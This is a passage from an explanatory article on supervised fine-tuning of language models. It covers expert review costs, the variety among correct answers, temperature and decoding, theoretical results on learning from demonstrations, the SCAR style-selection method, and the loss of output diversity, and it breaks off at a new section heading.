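| | Ordinary topic: cost per correct answer | Ordinary topic: share wrong | Hard topic: cost per correct answer | Hard topic: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
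| Generalist alone | $12.50 | 20% | $25.00 | 60% |
| Generalist with expert review | $31.05 | 5% | $87.65 | 15% |
| Expert alone | $63.16 | 5% | $66.67 | 10% |

On the ordinary topic, expert review gives the same error rate as expert writing for half the price. On the hard topic, expert writing is more accurate, and it is also cheaper because expert reviewers spend so long checking and rewriting answers.

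The generalist alone is always cheapest per correct answer, but that figure ignores the damage done by the wrong ones. If each wrong answer left in the data costs the developer d dollars, through worse model behaviour or later repairs, review on the ordinary topic becomes worthwhile when

(10 + 0.2d) / 0.8 > (29.50 + 0.05d) / 0.95

which means when d is more than $94. A wrong film recommendation may not cost that much, while a wrong dose could cost far more.

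A second expert review would raise the cost on the ordinary topic to about $46 per correct answer, still less than having one expert write alone, and cut the share of wrong answers to 1.25%. This assumes that the second reviewer catches 75% of the errors the first one missed. If both overlook the same kinds of mistake, the second review would catch far fewer.

A developer can replace the invented numbers with results from a small trial. Generalists and specialists would answer the same 100 prompts, and the developer would time the writing and the reviews. Other specialists would check every answer without knowing who wrote it. The trial should measure each topic separately, because an average over cooking and cardiology could lead the developer to overpay for cooking answers and accept too many errors in cardiology.

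## What does a model learn when several different answers are correct?

Even if every demonstration in a campaign were correct, writers would answer the same prompt differently. One might answer the egg question in a sentence, another might write a numbered list, and a third might ask whether the user wants the yolk soft or hard. SFT trains the model to predict the particular answer the writer chose, rather than treating these answers as interchangeable.

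### Why the loss has a floor

Let p(y | x) be the share of writers who give answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the probability the model gives it. With enough demonstrations, the average loss on that prompt is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the writers' answers, which measures how varied they are. Training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the writers, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The ideal imitator therefore gives each answer the same probability as the writers do, and its loss equals the entropy.

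Suppose 60% of writers give the sentence, 30% give the list and 10% ask the question, and writers who pick the same style use the same words. The entropy is then 0.90 nats.

| Model's probabilities (sentence, list, question) | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.85 |

All three models give only good answers. The last is the most consistent, yet its loss is about twice that of the first.

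The entropy also makes it misleading to compare losses between campaigns. If every writer switched to the sentence, the lowest possible loss on this prompt would fall from 0.90 to 0, whether or not this helped users.

### Sampling and the likeliest answer

The style a user sees depends on how the developer sets the model to choose tokens. Ordinary sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so out of 100 users, about 60 get the sentence, 30 the list and 10 the question. Someone who asks twice has a 54% chance of getting two different styles.

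Developers can make the most likely style appear more often by lowering a setting called temperature, τ. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 is ordinary sampling. At 0.5, the three styles appear 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, and near 0 every user gets the sentence. Developers apply temperature to one token at a time, but the percentages are the same here because the first token determines the style.

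The most probable answer isn't always in the most common style. Suppose 60% of people answer with a sentence, 30% with a list and 10% with a question. If the sentence has 30 equally common wordings and the list has 15, each of those wordings has a probability of 2%. If everyone who asks the question writes "Soft or hard?", that wording has a probability of 10%. A search for the single most probable answer would therefore return the question, even though it is the rarest style.

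Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found this effect in models trained on millions of translated sentences. In 1.1–2.0% of the training pairs, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the original. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, but after three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue copying, while a real translation could still continue in several ways. They used beam search, which keeps a set number of partial translations and extends the most probable ones. Copies made up 2.6% of the English–French outputs when the search kept one candidate and 3.5% when it kept 20.

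They also deliberately added copies to a clean dataset. With 20 candidates, replacing 1% of the translations with copies lowered the model's score by up to 3.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A stock reply in a set of demonstrations could gain a similar advantage at low temperature if the other replies begin in many different ways.

### When styles blend

An ideal imitator settles on a style in its first few tokens and keeps to it, because each later token depends on the text so far. A weak model may learn how common each feature is without learning which features belong together. Suppose the opening, layout and ending of an answer each come in three styles, and the model picks each one separately at 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that all three match is

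0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.24

About three-quarters of its answers would mix styles. Its loss would be 2.69, compared with 0.90 for the ideal imitator, so further training tends to reduce the mixing if the model has the capacity to learn the connections.

A model that mixes two correct methods can produce a wrong one, whereas mixing styles may only make an answer awkward. Suppose one writer's instructions for boiling an egg say to lower it into boiling water and take it out after six minutes. Another writer's say to start the egg in cold water, bring the water to the boil and take the egg out three minutes later. If the model's instructions say to start the egg in cold water and take it out after six minutes, the egg will be nearly raw.

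Ott and colleagues' models had a related weakness. Their probabilities for single tokens were accurate on average, but the models spread probability too widely across possible translations. Even 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9% of the total probability, and the samples were often poor translations. *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as oversmoothing. These results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in current models, which are far more capable.

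### Learning which answers are correct

If all three egg answers are good, a model doesn't need to learn how often writers choose each one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of SFT on this idea. It treats SFT as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward that depends on both. The context is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and in the simplest version the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learner sees one demonstration per prompt and never sees a reward. It succeeds if it is right almost as often as the writer, whichever correct answers it gives.

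No learner can do this without some assumption about what it is learning. The usual assumption is that the writer's behaviour matches one of a limited set of candidate policies. Under that assumption, maximum likelihood, the method behind SFT, works well. But such a policy has to describe all of the writer's choices, including which of a million correct proofs a mathematician writes. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited set, and they let the writer choose among correct answers in any way. They show that this is a weaker assumption when the writer is always correct.

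Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption even if every demonstration is correct, for example when the model is too flexible. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only metric units and another accepts metric or imperial. The metric-only rule is the true one, so all the demonstrations use metric units, which fits both rules. Because the likelihood depends only on the training prompts, a model that uses metric units on those prompts and imperial units on all others has a perfect training loss but gets almost every new prompt wrong. A perfect likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee good answers, but SFT wouldn't necessarily fail here, because real networks seldom generalise this way.

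A model can also be too rigid, for example if it must spread its probability evenly over all the answers that a rule accepts. Suppose rule A accepts ten answers and rule B accepts 11, with one answer in common. B is the true rule, and the writer always gives the shared answer. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/11 under B, so A fits better no matter how many demonstrations there are. The model then gives A's ten answers equally often and is right only 10% of the time, although it would have been right every time if it had repeated the one answer it had seen.

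### A learner that hedges between rules

Joshi and colleagues' alternative gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and goes through the demonstrations in order. When writers are always correct, each round has three steps:

1. Give the answer whose supporting rules have the largest total weight.
2. See the writer's demonstration, and remove every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

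The third step may seem odd, because the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong. Suppose there are three candidate rules for the egg question, and the sentence and the list each start with two supporting rules. The learner breaks the tie by giving the sentence, but the writer's demonstration is the list.

| Answers the rule accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 0 |
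| Sentence or list | 1 | 1 |
| List or question | 1 | 2 |

Next time, the learner gives the list, which both remaining rules accept.

The total weight can never rise. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rules that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the writer's. It removes the first group and doubles the second. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles with every mistake the learner makes. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total, the number of rules |R|. Therefore

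M ≤ log₂ |R|

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules can make nearly as many mistakes as there are rules.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a fixed set of demonstrations. To come within ε of the writer's accuracy, the learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log |R| / ε if the writer is always correct. If the writer sometimes makes mistakes, the number is proportional to log |R| / ε² in the worst case. Neither number depends on how many correct answers each prompt has. If every answer is correct, for example, a learner needs no demonstrations to answer well, though no number of demonstrations would let it predict which answer a writer will choose on a new prompt.

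Developers can't use this method directly because it keeps a weight for every rule, and a network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32N) rules. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation would beat ordinary SFT. But their result shows that variety among correct answers doesn't have to make learning harder.

### Giving the user several answers

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) analyses the case where a model can offer several answers and only the best one counts, for instance when a program tests each piece of code. The model still learns from one demonstration per prompt, so the result is about offering more answers rather than collecting more demonstrations.

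Letting a model give a second answer helps most when writers make mistakes. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and writers give the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the writers' accuracy, a model that gives one answer has to learn which answer is more common. That takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations, because the difference is so small. A model that can give two answers is always right because it gives both.

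In general, letting the model give two or more answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε, however poor the writers are. Letting it give k answers also reduces the part that depends on the number of candidate rules from log |R| to log |R| / log k. This second reduction can disappear if the model has to match the writer under every candidate rule at once, but the first remains. Neither reduction helps an assistant that gives one reply to a user who can't tell whether it is right.

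### What one demonstration leaves out

A demonstration shows that one answer is acceptable but gives no information about the others. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied how this missing information affects learning. A set of candidate rules is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a finite number of examples is enough to make the learner's error small with high probability. Hanneke and colleagues compared three kinds of training data: the full list of correct answers to each prompt, a yes-or-no verdict on an answer the learner proposes, and a single demonstration.

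Their main example can be put in terms of an assistant that can ask a clarifying question, give a short answer or give a long one. Under most of the candidate rules, asking is always acceptable and so is one of the two answers, but which answer varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. Under the one remaining rule, both answers are always acceptable and asking never is.

A full list of the correct responses to one prompt shows the model whether clarifying questions are acceptable. It can then always ask one if they are, or always answer briefly if they aren't. But if the writers never ask questions, their demonstrations contain only short and long answers, whichever rule determines what is correct. The model then can't identify the rule, so on a new prompt a question, a short answer or a long answer could be wrong. No number of these demonstrations would solve this, but a single yes-or-no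 verdict on a clarifying question would.

A model can learn a rule that fits every demonstration and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt are a sentence, a list and a question. Only the sentence and the list are correct, and the writer always gives the list. The rule "give a list or a question" fits every demonstration, but a model that learned it might ask the question, which is wrong. Giving the list is safe because both this rule and the correct one, "give a sentence or a list", allow it.

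Hanneke and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. If each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, a set of rules is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full lists. Groups of ℓ + 1 are large enough because, if many rules have no answer in common, some ℓ + 1 or fewer of them already have none in common. Any one of the rules allows at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers, at least one other rule rejects it. Choosing one such rule per answer adds at most ℓ rules to the first, and together they have no answer in common.

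Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can also require many of them. In the worst case, the number needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of correct answers per prompt, compared with roughly 1/ε when training on full lists of correct answers. With three correct answers per prompt, halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' guarantee, which covers finite sets of rules, because the worst case here uses an infinite set.

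These results are hard to apply to essays or advice, where there is no practical limit on the number of correct answers. Still, they give a reason to record more than one approved answer per prompt. A reviewer who notes that a clarifying question would also have been acceptable adds information that more demonstrations might never provide.

### When imitation beats its teachers

Verma's *What Broke & Why* states the common view that a model trained to imitate someone can be no better than that person. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for ordinary sampling. If all writers answer the same prompts equally often, the ideal imitator's accuracy equals the writers' average accuracy, so it cannot beat the best writer.

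Low temperature instead turns the mixture into something like a majority vote. The table shows the accuracy of an ideal imitator in three invented campaigns.

| Writers' answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, ten different errors at 3% each | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% right, twenty different errors at 4% each | 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one error | 40% | 31% | 0% |

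In the second campaign, writers are usually wrong, but the right answer is still more common than any single wrong answer. In the third, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate because most writers make the same error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human chess games. They trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess, using only players rated below a chosen limit. The training data included the moves and the result of each game, but not the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

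The likely explanation is that weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good moves. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

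Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players vary less in their moves, so a vote corrects fewer errors. They found less variety in that model's data, but three models are too few to establish the cause, and they could measure variety only in positions that occur often. They also found that language models scored higher on a reading test at lower temperatures. That supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show a model outperforming the people it learned from.

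### Knowing different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used simulated experts instead of people. The researchers gave each expert a different set of correct and false beliefs about fictional people and places, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, on simple sentences expressing those beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

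Even when non-experts share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge they often do, a model can outperform everyone it learned from if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a nurse gets 90% of medical prompts and 40% of legal prompts right, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each is right 65% of the time over equal numbers of both. If they split every topic equally, a model that samples from the mixture also scores 65%. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, the model scores

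0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%

This works even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule it out, because it assumes that everyone answers the same prompts equally often. Abreu and colleagues confirmed the effect with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their expertise. A drawback of specialisation is that it also tied the nurse's disclaimer to medical prompts.

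A model might also combine what different people know. If one expert knows who employs a person and another knows which city the employer is in, a model that learns both facts may be able to name the city where the person works, although neither expert could.

It is unclear whether these results apply to assistants, because the experiments relied on repetition. A chess opening recurs in thousands of games, and the simulated experts repeated the same facts many times. Projects that collect demonstrations for assistants seldom gather several answers to one prompt. Even if they did, ten writers who agree on the content of a long answer may word it ten different ways, which would split the vote between wordings.

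### When demonstrators get in each other's way

Mixing good demonstrations from several people can make a robot perform worse. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) taught a robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. One skilled person gave 15 demonstrations, always lifting the pan and tilting it forward, and the robot succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people each added five demonstrations without guidance. Some tilted the pan sideways, and average success fell to 30%. The same four people then gave five demonstrations each with guidance, and success rose to 85%.

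The guidance included examples of the existing style and live feedback, as people moved the arm, on whether each action was compatible with it. An action counted as incompatible if it was far from the model's prediction in a familiar situation, while any action was acceptable in an unfamiliar one. If too much of a demonstration was incompatible, the system rejected it and showed the person the incompatible parts next to a compatible example.

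The gain may be partly due to practice, because all four people did the unguided session first. The gain was also smaller in simulation. Success at putting a nut on a peg was 15.7% with guidance, 13.3% for the original model and 9.6% without guidance. Success at placing a hammer in a drawer was 31.8% with guidance, 24.7% for the original model and 20.8% without guidance.

The comparison with text is only partial, because Gandhi and colleagues' models predicted movements as continuous numbers and were trained to minimise squared error. If half the demonstrators steer ten centimetres to the left of a cup and half steer ten centimetres to the right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which goes straight into the cup. A language model instead gives each answer its own probability. If half the writers say "six minutes" and half say "ten", it gives "six" and "ten" a probability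 of 50% each and "eight" a probability of zero.

But averaging may not be the whole explanation. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a model that could represent two different movements at once. Its success rate still fell when they added data from the least compatible person, from 8.0% to 4.7% with the nut and from 11.3% to 6.7% with the hammer, although differences this small could be chance. The robots also learned from only a few dozen demonstrations, while a language model starts with extensive knowledge of how people write. The blended egg recipe is probably the closest equivalent in text, and a stronger model should produce fewer blends like it.

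The aims also differ, since it doesn't matter how the egg reaches the plate, but users have reasons to prefer a short answer or a long one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first demonstrator's preferences as the standard. If that person pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same.

For text, the greater danger is that a compatibility score could lead developers to reject corrections. Suppose the existing writers all believe eggs cook faster in the mountains, and a new writer says they cook more slowly. The prompt is familiar and the new answer is unlikely under the model, so the answer would be scored as incompatible. Before asking the new writer to conform, a developer should have someone check which answer is right.

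## Does a uniform style make demonstrations more effective?

Some evidence suggests that language models learn better from demonstrations written in a uniform style. Li, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAR* that among training sets of similar quality, those with a more uniform style produced better models. But the most uniform answers in their experiments came from other language models, so something besides uniformity may have helped.

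### Two parts of style

Li and colleagues divide style into linguistic form and instructional surprisal. Linguistic form is how an answer presents its content, including tone, sentence structure and bullet points. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the prompt. When asked about sorting algorithms, for example, GPT-3.5 tends to suggest a common one such as merge sort, while people sometimes suggest an obscure one or invent their own.

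They measure form with six statistics, including sentence length, punctuation and readability. The main statistic is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which they calculate for function words such as "the" and "of". A training set is uniform in form if this ratio has a small standard deviation across answers.

For surprisal they use perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens is

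PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.25, the answer's perplexity is 4. Perplexity is calculated from the same log-probabilities as the SFT loss, so a low-perplexity answer is one to which the model already assigns a high probability. Li and colleagues calculated perplexity with the base model Llama 3 8B, which they also fine-tuned for their tests of general questions. Their measure of surprisal therefore also measures how familiar the answers were to that model before fine-tuning.

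### Three versions of each answer

The experiment began with human answers to the 1,000 general prompts in LIMA, whose creators aimed for a consistent style, and to 10,000 coding questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-3.5 then produced two more versions of each answer. For the first, it rewrote the human answer with instructions to keep the meaning, which changes the form but should leave the content about as surprising as before. For the second, it wrote its own answer from the prompt alone.

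Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version of the LIMA answers and CodeLlama 7B on each version of the coding answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare Llama 3 8B's answers with GPT-4's, correcting for length, and ran automatic tests on CodeLlama's programs. They also used GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness and correctness of 100 answers from each training set.

| | Human | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | From scratch by GPT-3.5 |
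|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA: spread of type-token ratio | 19.5 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| LIMA: spread of perplexity | 8.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| LIMA: helpfulness, correctness | 4.32, 4.37 | 4.05, 4.32 | 4.18, 4.49 |
| LIMA: win rate against GPT-4 | 2.29% | 4.07% | 7.15% |
| Coding: spread of type-token ratio | 22.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Coding: spread of perplexity | 1.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Coding: helpfulness, correctness | 3.34, 3.57 | 3.65, 3.60 | 3.55, 3.50 |
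| Coding: programs right at first attempt | 31.65% | 31.66% | 35.11% |

The LIMA results fit the claim well, since the win rate tripled as style became more uniform while rated quality stayed about the same. The coding results fit it less well. Rewriting cut the spread of the type-token ratio by nearly two-thirds and that of perplexity by more than three-quarters, but the share of correct programs did not change. Training on answers written from scratch raised that share by 3.5 points, although these answers were barely more uniform than the rewritten ones.

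Li and colleagues also ran the comparison without the prompts on which rewriting had changed perplexity too much. On the remaining 944 coding prompts, the three scores were 26.6%, 29.8% and 31.0%, so most of the gain now came from rewriting. This result is stronger evidence for uniform form, but it is a concern that the pattern depends so much on which prompts are included.

Uniform answers did not help when their quality was too low. Llama 2 13B also wrote coding answers from scratch, and their form was about as uniform as that of the GPT-3.5 answers. GPT-4 rated them 2.09 for helpfulness and 1.93 for correctness. The model trained on them got 25.1% of programs right, well below the 31.65% for the model trained on human answers.

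GPT-4 also rated Llama 2 13B's answers on LIMA below the human ones (3.66 for helpfulness and 3.78 for correctness), yet training on Llama's answers gave a win rate of 6.80%. Unlike a program's pass or fail result on its tests, a win rate depends on the judge's preferences.

### How SCAR selects answers

SCAR is also the name of the selection method that Li and colleagues built on these findings. A small network gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

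max(0, α − R(x, preferred answer) + R(x, other answer))

The loss is zero once the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's by at least α. The network is trained to score model-written answers above rewritten ones, and both above human ones. Training skips pairs in which GPT-3.5 rated either answer below a quality threshold. The developer then uses the network to score a new dataset and trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

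SCAR scores each answer separately, although uniformity is a property of a whole set. In effect, it measures how much an answer resembles what GPT-3.5 would write from scratch. The selected answers resemble one another because they all resemble GPT-3.5's.

Small selected subsets can do well. The official version of OLMo 7B, trained on about 320,000 examples, had a win rate of 3.86%. Training on 5,000 examples selected by SCAR gave 5.64%, and training on 2,500, less than 1% of the data, gave 4.08%. However, the score on MMLU fell from 38.6% with the full data to 26.4% with 2,500 examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of this drop, because the scoring required an exact match. Li and colleagues didn't train OLMo on random subsets of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in win rate came from SCAR's choices.

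With Llama 3 8B, SCAR helped much less when people had written all the candidate examples than when GPT-3.5 had. Training on SCAR's top 1,000 of 10,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of human-written answers, gave a win rate of 2.67%, compared with 2.34% for all 10,000 and 2.13% for a random 1,000. With 10,000 examples of GPT-3.5's writing, collected in several different ways, SCAR's top 1,000 gave 6.61%, compared with 3.64% for the full set. The 1,000 longest GPT-3.5 answers also gave 6.61%.

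### Uniform, or just familiar?

GPT-3.5's answers were more alike than the human ones and more familiar to the model being trained. On the filtered LIMA prompts, average perplexity fell from 4.42 for human answers to 2.51 for answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch, while the standard deviation fell from 1.53 to 0.64. Perplexity can't go below 1, so familiar answers have less room to differ in perplexity. As a share of the average's distance above 1, the standard deviation hardly changed, falling from 45% to 42%.

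Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tested familiarity more directly in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They had GPT-4 answer mathematics questions and paraphrase its answers, then sorted the versions into a low-perplexity (familiar) set and a high-perplexity (unfamiliar) set. A Mistral model solved 30.3% of algebra problems after training on the familiar set and 23.1% after training on the unfamiliar set. But paraphrasing may also have made the text worse. When they repeated the experiment with Claude, the familiar set gave the same results as Claude's original answers, which suggests that the unfamiliar set consisted mostly of paraphrases.

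They also had Mistral rewrite human solutions in its own style, then trained it on the rewrites. This raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though they discarded about a quarter of the rewrites for having wrong final answers. No stronger model was involved, so the gain didn't come from learning from one. It could still have come from uniformity, since Mistral had written all the solutions.

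Another experiment separates familiarity from having a single author. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from several models. For each prompt, they kept the answer to which the base model gave the highest probability, whichever model wrote it. Training on this mixture beat training on answers from the strongest model alone by up to 13.8 points. This supports familiarity as the explanation, but they didn't measure style, and the selected answers may have been more alike than the pool they came from.

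*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) also found that perplexity consistently predicts how well SFT works, based on more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. But perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an answer can have high perplexity because of its wording, even if the model would readily give the same content in other words.

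Familiarity doesn't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. Picking the 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers with the lowest perplexity gave a win rate of 4.54%, compared with 6.61% for SCAR. On the filtered coding prompts, rewriting improved the score by 3.3 points although average perplexity hardly changed (1.85 before, 1.84 after). But rewriting also cut the average sentence from 124 words to 46. It therefore changed the typical style as well as how much the style varied, and a better typical style could produce the same gain.

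### Does the judge prefer model-written text?

Another problem with the LIMA win rates is that a language model chose the winners. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had Llama models compare summaries of 100 news articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored model-written summaries 0.62 higher than human ones on average. The human summaries may have been worse, so this gap isn't necessarily bias. But fine-tuning a smaller Llama judge on human-written answers reduced its gap from 0.56 to almost zero, so at least some of the preference depends on the judge's training data.

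A judge's taste can't explain the coding results, because automatic tests scored those. It could explain much of the rise from 2.29% to 7.15% on LIMA. Having people judge the same answers without knowing which model produced them would help settle this.

### An experiment that would isolate uniformity

Li and colleagues had no training set of human answers rewritten in a uniform style with their content unchanged. To create one, researchers could take 1,000 prompts with checked human answers and have human editors rewrite each answer in four styles, such as terse, conversational, bulleted and formal, without changing the facts or advice. The researchers would then train one model on each style and a fifth on a mixture, with one of the four versions chosen at random for each prompt.

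On average, the mixture would match the four uniform sets in length, quality and perplexity, so the main difference would be uniformity. Suppose the models trained on a single style score 30, 34, 36 and 40, an average of 35. If the model trained on the mixture also scores 35, uniformity made no difference, and the developer should choose the best style. If it scores 31, uniformity added four points. Comparing the four styles would also show whether models learn better from the more familiar ones.

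At 15 minutes per rewrite, 4,000 rewrites would take 1,000 hours. A language model could do the work more cheaply, but its writing patterns would appear in all four styles. The developer should also repeat each training run several times, since a four-point gap between single runs could be due to chance.

### What uniformity costs

Uniform training data can make a model's answers less varied. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama models on answers written by people, by one model or by several models, all to the same Dolly prompts. They measured the perplexity of the trained models' answers under the original Llama, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter version, average perplexity was 1.30 before this training. It was 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from several models and 2.68 after training on answers from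 people. The one model was Llama itself, so this comparison can't separate the effect of uniform data from the effect of a model imitating its own writing. High perplexity can also mean that answers are erratic rather than usefully varied.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of the model Olmo 3. In the first, SFT on answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. The second, trained on a broader mix of sources, had 38% less variety than the base model after SFT. But the second version started from the first, so it had regained variety rather than kept it, and the two training sets also contained different kinds of task. After all later training, the two versions had about the same variety.

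Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following test.

Varied demonstrations may not prevent fine-tuning from narrowing a model's outputs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on 950 LIMA examples and a few dozen metaphors written by Claude, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under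 Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute more of the narrowing to SFT itself, because it neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations and makes the model lose some of its earlier knowledge. *The Price of Format* (2025) traces part of the lost diversity to chat templates, the fixed markers around each message, which no change in writing style would remove.

Adding variety can also lower quality. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), SFT reduced the overlap in wording between a model's comments on students' essays by 12.6%, but only 75% of the resulting comments met the standard for accuracy or relevance.

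### Varied reasoning can pay off later

Uniform content may be a particular disadvantage if reinforcement learning follows SFT. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained one model on solutions with varied sequences of reasoning steps and another on solutions with similar sequences. Both sets were correct, model-written and chosen from the same pool. After identical reinforcement learning, each model had eight attempts at puzzles of kinds that had not appeared in SFT. The share of puzzles solved at least once was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model trained on varied solutions.

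In a related test on mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions was slightly less accurate. It was more likely, however, to get a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others, and this kind of reinforcement learning needs such mixed results because it compares attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed result in G attempts is

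1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both are right 50% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the first model never gets a mix of right and wrong answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing. The second gets such a mix on each problem more than 99% of the time.

*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) found a similar reversal with questions about telecommunications. On its two benchmarks, models trained on data from a single teacher model scored higher straight after SFT (72.0 and 59.0, against 68.0 and 42.0 with several teachers). After reinforcement learning, the models trained on data from several teachers scored higher (75.0 on both, against 65.2 and 72.9 with a single teacher). The team also prompted the teachers differently for the two datasets, so the number of teachers may not be the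 only cause.

Li and colleagues tested their models only after SFT, so they could have missed a drawback of this kind. But the result about reasoning is compatible with a uniform style, since varied solutions still improved mathematics results by 3.4 to 6.2 points when one model had written every candidate. A developer could likewise ask writers to use the same layout while letting them solve problems by different methods.

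### Can varied prompts make up for a uniform style?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their selected answers use a slightly narrower range of words, but they argue that variety in prompts matters more than variety in answers, and that their subsets preserve prompt variety. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) offers some support for the claim about prompts, as varied prompts combined with step-by-step answers were enough for SFT to generalize to much harder tasks. Li and colleagues also recommend removing duplicate prompts before selection, because SCAR could otherwise select the same high-scoring example several times.

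Li and colleagues base their claim that prompts matter more on earlier research, and did not vary prompts and style separately to compare their effects. Their reply also concerns how well a model handles new tasks, not how much its answers to one request vary. A model trained on thousands of different prompts may handle unfamiliar tasks well and still suggest the same name to everyone who asks what to call a cat.

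## How much do wrong or poor demonstrations lower a model's performance?

Two papers from Meta in 2023 reported that a small set of good demonstrations works better than a much larger set of mediocre ones, but neither measured how much wrong answers lower a model's score. Later experiments measured this and got widely different results. In some, replacing every correct solution with an incorrect one barely changed the score, while in others, making 30% of the answers wrong cut it by a quarter.

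### Fewer and better examples

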